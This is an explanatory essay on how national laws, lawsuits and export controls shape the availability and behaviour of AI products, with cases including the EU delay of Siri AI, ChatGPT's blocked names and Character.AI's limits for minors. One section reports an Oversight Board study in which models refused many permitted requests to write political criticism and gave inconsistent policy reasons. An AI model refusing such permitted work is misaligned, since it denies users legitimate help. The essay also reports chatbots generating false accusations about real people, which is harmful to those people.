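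Apple Watch owners lose Siri AI too, although the Act does not cover the watch, because the watch version depends on a paired iPhone. A legal restriction on one product can therefore affect others that depend on it.

Apple's first set of AI features also came late to Europe (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). It reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones in April 2025. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, spoke on 30 June 2026 without agreeing on a launch, though *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tone as friendly. Apple released the new iPhone software on 14 September without Siri AI for the EU. The most hopeful estimate for its launch there is spring 2027 (Aymeric, 2026, *Siri AI*).

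*Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese customers are also waiting. The Digital Markets Act does not apply in China, so Apple must have other reasons for the delay there.

### American export controls

These products were withheld because of laws in the users' own country or state. With export controls, the provider's home government decides who abroad may have the product. According to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, US export controls led Anthropic to pull two models in 2026, the widely available Fable and a version of Mythos that only selected organisations could use.

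The GovAI researchers think that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. Several of the most capable models, such as OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind, have also gone only to selected organisations. The study found no European delays in early 2026, but it counted only public releases, which excludes these models. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, was released, so the interruption did not end the series.

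A provider has much less freedom under an export control than under a foreign safety law. It cannot decide that the foreign market is worth the legal consequences, because its headquarters, staff and most of its assets are within reach of the government that made the rule. European governments cannot lift the restriction by relaxing their own laws either.

### Changes that followed false accusations

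Companies have also withdrawn or altered AI products because of false accusations, but in two well-known cases they did so worldwide. In late 2024 users in several countries noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message before writing certain names. These included Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whose lawyers had threatened to sue; Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to sexual harassment; and Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante.

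In autumn 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, one of Google's downloadable models, had generated a false rape allegation against her, which she called defamation. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, saying it had never intended the model for consumers asking factual questions. Developers could still use it through the API.

OpenAI blocked names worldwide, although output filters are among the easiest parts of a chatbot to vary by country. Limiting the block on Hood's name to Australia would have had little benefit for OpenAI, since few people elsewhere ask about a mayor in Victoria. It would also have left the falsehood about him available in other countries where he could have sued.

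These cases suggest that defamation law leads companies to restrict what their AI products say about individual people. A company that fears a claim can block its chatbot from discussing the person involved and keep the rest of the product on sale, so it has little reason to leave the country. That would change if claims became too frequent to handle individually, or if courts ordered providers to prevent false accusations in advance, which blocking a list of names could not do.

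### Whether delays are a bargaining tactic

Companies usually blame regulators when they delay a product. Google's president for Europe, Matt Brittin, complained in 2024 that the EU had introduced more than 100 laws affecting the digital economy since 2019. Consumer and privacy groups reject this account. Sébastien Pant of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Euronews that consumers miss nothing when a company cannot guarantee that its product respects the law. Others think companies withhold products to get the law changed.

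The table compares seven cases by how much the company withheld.

| Product and place | Kind of law | What people there could still use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 | Data protection | Microsoft's Bing chat, which ran on an OpenAI model |
| Claude 3 Opus in the EU, spring 2024 | Probably data protection | The same model through the API |
| Llama 4 in the EU, from April 2025 | Probably data protection | Products that companies elsewhere had built on it |
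| Siri AI in the EU, 2026 | Competition | Siri AI on Macs and Vision Pro |
| Ash in Illinois, 2025 | Rules on therapy | General chatbots |
| Civitai in the UK, from July 2025 | Safety duties | Nothing from Civitai |
| Chub AI in Australia, by 2026 | Safety duties | Nothing from Chub AI |

Anthropic, Meta and Apple withheld only the part of the product that seemed to carry the legal risk. This supports their claim that the law was the cause, because a company that only wanted to punish Europeans would have no reason to give them the new Siri on Macs. Civitai and Chub AI left altogether, probably because small companies lack the lawyers and engineers to separate the legal parts of a product from the illegal ones.

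Apple's delay in launching Siri AI on iPhones in the EU can have a legal cause and still be a bargaining tactic. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to give rivals equal access if it launches the product, and Apple can hold back the launch in the hope that this requirement will be eased. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that Mark Gurman, Bloomberg's Apple specialist, interprets the delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission. According to Aymeric's summary of the same argument, Apple was counting on annoyed customers to turn against the regulator, but the tactic has been slow to work.

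Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, denied that the company was being "punitive over our feelings for the DMA", according to *Apple europe dma siri ai* (2026), which reproduces reporting by The Verge. Friso Bostoen, a professor of competition law at Tilburg University, accepts in the same article that opening a phone to rival assistants creates real security risks. He adds that judges in Britain and the United States have recently doubted Apple's security arguments in other cases.

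A third explanation is that companies delay products because they are unsure what the law requires, not as a tactic. Markeviciute (2026), in *The EU's Digital Markets Act*, objects to the Commission's comparison of the Act with a speed limit. Drivers know the limit in advance, whereas the Commission judges each gatekeeper's solution case by case and can revise its demands, which companies describe as moving goalposts. A company may therefore wait to avoid building the wrong thing. If so, delays should shrink as guidance accumulates, as they did for data protection between 2023 and 2026.

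Ash's notice in Illinois shows how hard it is to separate a company's motive for leaving from its motive for complaining. The company had a real reason to leave, because it faced a ban with penalties, but it also genuinely opposed the ban and used its withdrawal to ask its customers to lobby against it.

Delays seem to influence governments, whether or not companies intend them to. Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, wants policymakers to consider the risk of delay when they design and apply AI rules. The article treats the Digital Omnibus, the EU's plan to loosen its data rules, as a sign that the EU already does. By contrast, eSafety welcomed Chub AI's departure. Governments worry much less about losing a companion app with no moderators than about losing Siri or the latest Claude.

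This kind of bargaining requires an official who can grant something in return. The Commission can accept a technical solution under the Digital Markets Act, and the Garante could lift its order once OpenAI had changed its notices. Liability law has no such official, since a judge in Munich cannot promise a provider that nobody will sue next year, and the possible claimants have no connection to one another. A company that withheld a product over liability alone would therefore gain little by announcing the reason, and its decision would probably be missing from the public record that studies like GovAI's rely on.

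## When one safety standard is applied worldwide

People who complain that a worldwide product sinks to the "lowest common denominator" can mean opposite things. A child safety campaigner may mean that a chatbot protects everyone only as well as the most lenient country requires, which is a weakest-rule standard. A free speech lawyer may mean that it tells everyone only what the most restrictive country allows, which is a strictest-rule standard.

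A girl might ask a chatbot how to go without food in secret. If the weakest rule applies worldwide, the chatbot writes her a plan in both Leeds and Sydney, even though the Australian codes require safeguards against this. If the strictest rule applies worldwide, it refuses in both cities, and it may also refuse a nurse in Ohio who asks how patients hide an eating disorder.

Identical behaviour in every country does not prove that a provider is applying the strictest or the weakest country's rule worldwide, because it may simply be giving customers what they want. To show a strictest-rule standard, a change must follow pressure from an identifiable country and reach people whose own law does not require it. Evidence of a weakest-rule standard must show that a provider's product falls short of a strict country's law and that the provider leaves it unchanged there. This is illegal, so it lasts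 only where enforcement is weak. The best candidates for a weakest-rule standard are the 30 AI products in which Reuters found no visible preparation for the Australian codes, though Reuters looked a week before the deadline and some may have complied late.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, falling over the following weeks, according to Fortune (2025). The change affected about a tenth of its 20 million users, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Minors could still use features such as interactive stories.

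The ban applied in every country, but the age checks did not. On the day it took effect, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that only American accounts faced checks and that users in Brazil, New Zealand and Canada had seen none. Outside the United States, the ban depended on the date of birth users had entered. Australians got age checks in early 2026, around the time the binding codes took effect. *Is Character AI safe for kids?*, by the parental control software company Qustodio, found that after the announcement Character AI's terms still set a minimum age of 13, or 16 in the EU, and attributed the difference to privacy law.

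Character.AI had one rule worldwide but enforced it first where it was being sued. One of the suits was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case over a fourteen-year-old's suicide. On the day Garcia filed it in October 2024, the company introduced measures to stop minors having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

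Character.AI's 2025 statement announcing the ban cited news reports and questions from regulators. The company had a reason to leave out the lawsuits, since plaintiffs could use an admission that they had influenced the decision. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the ban to pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. Australia may have contributed, because its regulator, eSafety, had sent the company a legal notice on 16 October, thirteen days before the announcement. But the US Federal Trade Commission had questioned Character.AI in September, and American senators proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before the company acted. Most of the pressure was American, but the ban also applied to many teenagers in countries with no such rule.

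### Blocked names and the removal of Gemma

The names ChatGPT refused to write in late 2024 were not all linked to the same kind of legal claim. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists six and investigates why each was blocked. Brian Hood had threatened a defamation claim in Australia. Guido Scorza, of Italy's data protection authority, had written about using the GDPR to make OpenAI delete personal data. The American law professor Jonathan Turley had complained publicly about a false accusation, but told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Nobody found a convincing reason for the blocks on Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor, or David Faber, a television presenter.

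OpenAI first attributed the sixth block, on "David Mayer", to privacy, then to a tool that had flagged the name by mistake, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. By 3 December ChatGPT could write that name again, but The Independent found that other names still produced an error.

If the reasons Techdirt gives are right, OpenAI applied Australian defamation law and European privacy law to users in every country. Techdirt's readers noticed the block on Hood's name about a month after his threat, so OpenAI had been doing this for a year and a half before most users heard of it. However, the block affected only the ChatGPT apps, according to *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024). A company that built its own chatbot on OpenAI's API could still receive a false story about the mayor.

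OpenAI has since set up a formal procedure. According to its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone, even without an account, can ask the company to stop ChatGPT from giving out information about them that is inaccurate, excessive or out of date. Applicants must prove their identity, link to the relevant chats and explain what is wrong. OpenAI then weighs their privacy against free expression and the public interest, and considers whether they have a role in public life. It does not investigate disputed facts itself.

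A mayor could now expect OpenAI to consider the public's interest in the information before suppressing it. But OpenAI bases its procedure for these requests on privacy laws such as the GDPR, so a café owner in Munich has a legal right that supports the request, while one in Ohio may have to rely on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI does not say whether a successful request changes the answers that people in other countries receive.

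Google removed Gemma from AI Studio after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained about a false rape allegation the model had generated, and no foreign law explains the removal. The activist Robby Starbuck had also sued Google in Delaware over other false accusations.

The removal did not satisfy Senator Marsha Blackburn. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), published by her office, quotes a letter in which she said Gemma had been downloaded more than 200 million times. She argued that Google had contained nothing, because developers had already built the weights into hundreds of other products. She was right about the published weights, which Google cannot recall. She also reported that Google's main model, Gemini, did not repeat the accusation when asked the same question, and took this as proof that Google could have prevented Gemma from making it. One question put to a different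 model is weak evidence, but a product liability lawyer would still use the comparison to argue that a safer design existed.

Neither the blocked names nor the removal made the model itself more accurate, so a false accusation could still reach readers through other products.

### How European rules delayed ChatGPT's age prediction

In September 2025, three weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California, the company announced that it was building a system to guess users' ages, according to *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025). OpenAI launched the system on 20 January 2026.

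The system tries to identify accounts that belong to minors, including those whose owners gave a false age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals the system uses, such as the age of the account, hours of activity and patterns of use. If the system estimates that a user is under 18, or cannot determine the user's age, ChatGPT limits material such as sexual role play, depictions of self-harm and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. Adults who are restricted by mistake can lift the limits by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

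This system would make a girl in Leeds who had claimed to be twenty less likely to get her eating plan, although British law doesn't require a provider to withhold a plan that a model writes unaided. She would be protected by a feature that OpenAI announced after a lawsuit in California.

OpenAI launched its age-prediction system elsewhere first and planned to bring it to the EU some weeks later "to account for regional requirements". It did not name the requirements, but data protection law is the most likely. To identify minors, OpenAI also has to analyse the behaviour of adults, which the GDPR restricts. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* now gives an address for objections, and anyone who has verified their age is exempt. In Italy, Persona may ask for both a selfie and an identity document.

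For those weeks, European teenagers who had lied about their age had less protection than American ones. The delay was short, and teenagers who had given their real age already had the extra safeguards. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority had objected that nothing kept young children off ChatGPT, yet three years later the law it enforces seems to have slowed a better method of finding them.

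Other safety measures that depend on knowing the user, such as looking for signs of distress across past conversations, will face the same difficulty. Training a model to refuse a topic for everyone requires no personal data about the user. Strict privacy law may therefore push providers towards cruder measures, which restrict adults more.

Age prediction can also wrongly restrict adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the system flags 90% of them and 5% of adults. It would flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people it restricts would be adults. These figures are invented, and OpenAI's error rates may be better or worse.

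OpenAI gains the ability to divide its users by age instead of by country. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) linked the launch to the company's preparations to allow adult content. In the earlier invented example, a strict chatbot lost 10% of its revenue because every user got the strict version. If only minors got it, and they brought in a tenth of the revenue, the loss would be about 1%. A separate permissive version for Americans would then save 1 and add as much as 7 in legal costs. The provider would have little reason to keep one, and a single worldwide standard would be cheaper than before.

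### Usage policies and the criticism of governments

The main AI providers each publish one worldwide usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with their models. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 barred customers from using its models to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The EU's AI Act has banned the same practice, with the same exception, since February 2025. The policy also barred predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile alone, which the Act also bans. No general American law required these bans, so they are good evidence that EU rules spread worldwide in written policies. OpenAI probably lost very few customers because of them, and the policy doesn't show how often the company enforces them.

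The clauses that vary by country mostly concern contracts, privacy and age. OpenAI has separate terms of use for people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, without the arbitration clause it applies to Americans. In 2025 Google required developers serving users in those countries to use the paid version of its Gemini API, where it does not use prompts to improve its products. OpenAI's minimum age is 13, or higher where national law requires it.

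Most providers also tell their users to obey local law, so the same worldwide policy prohibits different things in different places. Writing a leaflet that mocks a king may break the policy in Thailand but not in Australia. The concern is that a model will apply the Thai rule in both countries.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI by asking for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. All the requests came from Australia. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and mentioned the Thai law against insulting the monarchy. Some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders, then criticised Donald Trump or King Charles.

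The refusals look more like a by-product of training than an attempt to apply the strictest country's law everywhere. A flyer for a protest in a country that jails protesters may resemble other requests that the model has learned to treat as dangerous. Thai law protects Thailand's king and not Britain's, so a model built to satisfy every country at once would also refuse to mock Thailand's king and agree to mock Britain's, wherever the user was. But the models still met about two thirds of the requests about restrictive countries, which would be poor compliance if the companies had intended it. A filter for users in Thailand would satisfy Thai law better and cost less.

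The Board concludes that it cannot determine the cause, and it warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable. The Board also used few prompts. The test still shows that people can encounter foreign restrictions without a decision by their own government, and that they have no easy way to notice. These restrictions come from criminal and political speech laws, so the test is weak evidence about the effects of liability law.

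### Whether American lawsuits set the worldwide floor

For child safety, the order of events suggests that pressure from the United States mattered more than foreign regulation until early 2026.

| Date | Legal pressure | What the provider did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI restricts sexual conversations with minors |
| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI announces parental controls and age prediction in September |
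| October 2025 | California adopts SB 243, eSafety questions companion apps, and US senators propose a ban for minors | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for minors |
| Early 2026 | Australia's binding codes approach | Character.AI adds age checks in Australia |
| August 2026 | The EU puts ChatGPT under its strictest platform duties | OpenAI has four months to comply |

Timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuits caused the changes, because the deaths behind them also led to headlines, hearings and worried parents. The other companion apps offer a rough comparison. None of the four that eSafety questioned had robust age checks at the time. Character.AI, which American families had sued repeatedly, then removed open-ended chat for minors everywhere. Chai and Nomi, which had faced far less litigation, made smaller changes after the regulator wrote to them. With so few companies,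 this is only suggestive, but it fits the view that American lawsuits lead companies to change their products if they have been sued or expect to be.

This worldwide minimum standard could weaken. Character.AI settled with Garcia, so no appeals court has decided what a careful provider must do. If an appeals court held that the First Amendment or Section 230 protects a chatbot's answers, providers could relax their safeguards in every country where regulators do not require them. American rulings also do little to explain why ChatGPT has blocked certain people's names, since OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*.

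The EU's influence is also growing. On 31 August 2026 it decided that its heaviest platform duties apply to ChatGPT, the first chatbot to face them, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply. In a lawsuit, a court considers whether one product harmed one family, while the EU's duties require OpenAI to look for dangers before anyone sues. Australia's duty of care will add a similar obligation in late 2027. If ChatGPT's safeguards change in the meantime, the cause will be harder to identify than it was in 2025.

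### Arguments over exporting strict rules

Supporters of strict liability can argue that it makes AI safer in every country, even if only one adopts it. A provider that has to pay for injuries in California will spend more to prevent them. Most of the expense lies in building and testing the safeguard, so extending it to other countries costs little. People gain protection that their own legislators have not provided, as the girl in Leeds did. Small countries benefit most, because a provider would rather leave a small market than build a safeguard for it alone. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, hoped that the company's ban "raises the bar for everybody else".

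The best objection to strict liability is that users can move to providers the law cannot reach. A fifteen-year-old who loses a favourite character on Character.AI can look for a similar one elsewhere, and most of the companion chatbots Reuters reviewed had no safeguards. If enough teenagers switch, careful companies shrink and children are no safer.

The objection is strong for companion apps and weaker for general assistants. In eSafety's survey, 79% of Australians aged 10 to 17 had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. A safeguard in the few assistants most children use will therefore reach most children, even if the most attached companion users go elsewhere.

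The safeguard may also harm those attached users. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that Berkeley bioethics professor Jodi Halpern feared some young people could be at risk of suicide after losing their chatbots, and asked California to issue a public warning. Character.AI had reduced their hours gradually and pointed them to other support. Liability gives a company a stronger reason to end a dangerous relationship between a child and a chatbot than to worry about how the child copes afterwards.

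The opposing argument is that strict liability in one country restricts people elsewhere whose own law allows the content. For more than a year, ChatGPT would not answer Americans' questions about an American law professor, although no American court had ordered this. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, objects that people in the professor's position can only choose between a false reputation and disappearing. He asks whether the right to be forgotten needs a counterpart, a right to be known. There is also a democratic objection, since voters in Ohio cannot remove the legislators in Canberra or the judges in Munich whose decisions change what a chatbot will tell them.

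Defenders of strict rules can reasonably answer that the provider chooses how far a restriction spreads. No court in Munich or Canberra made OpenAI block Hood's name for Americans. If Meyers is right that companies keep unpopular rules local, the restrictions that spread should be those few customers mind. Lenient rules can spread the same way. When a provider gives Australians a chatbot designed only for the American market of a few years ago, American legislators' choice affects Australians too.

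The answer depends on whether customers notice the restriction. They notice when a chatbot refuses to write a bedtime story, but a reader who has never heard of Turley won't notice that he is missing, and someone who asks one model for one protest flyer can't tell that it would have written a different one. The Oversight Board therefore wants providers to tell users when a law or government request has shaped a refusal, and to name the country. A provider could easily do this for a filter it added in response to a particular complaint, but it may not know which country's law, if any, caused a refusal that the model learned in training.
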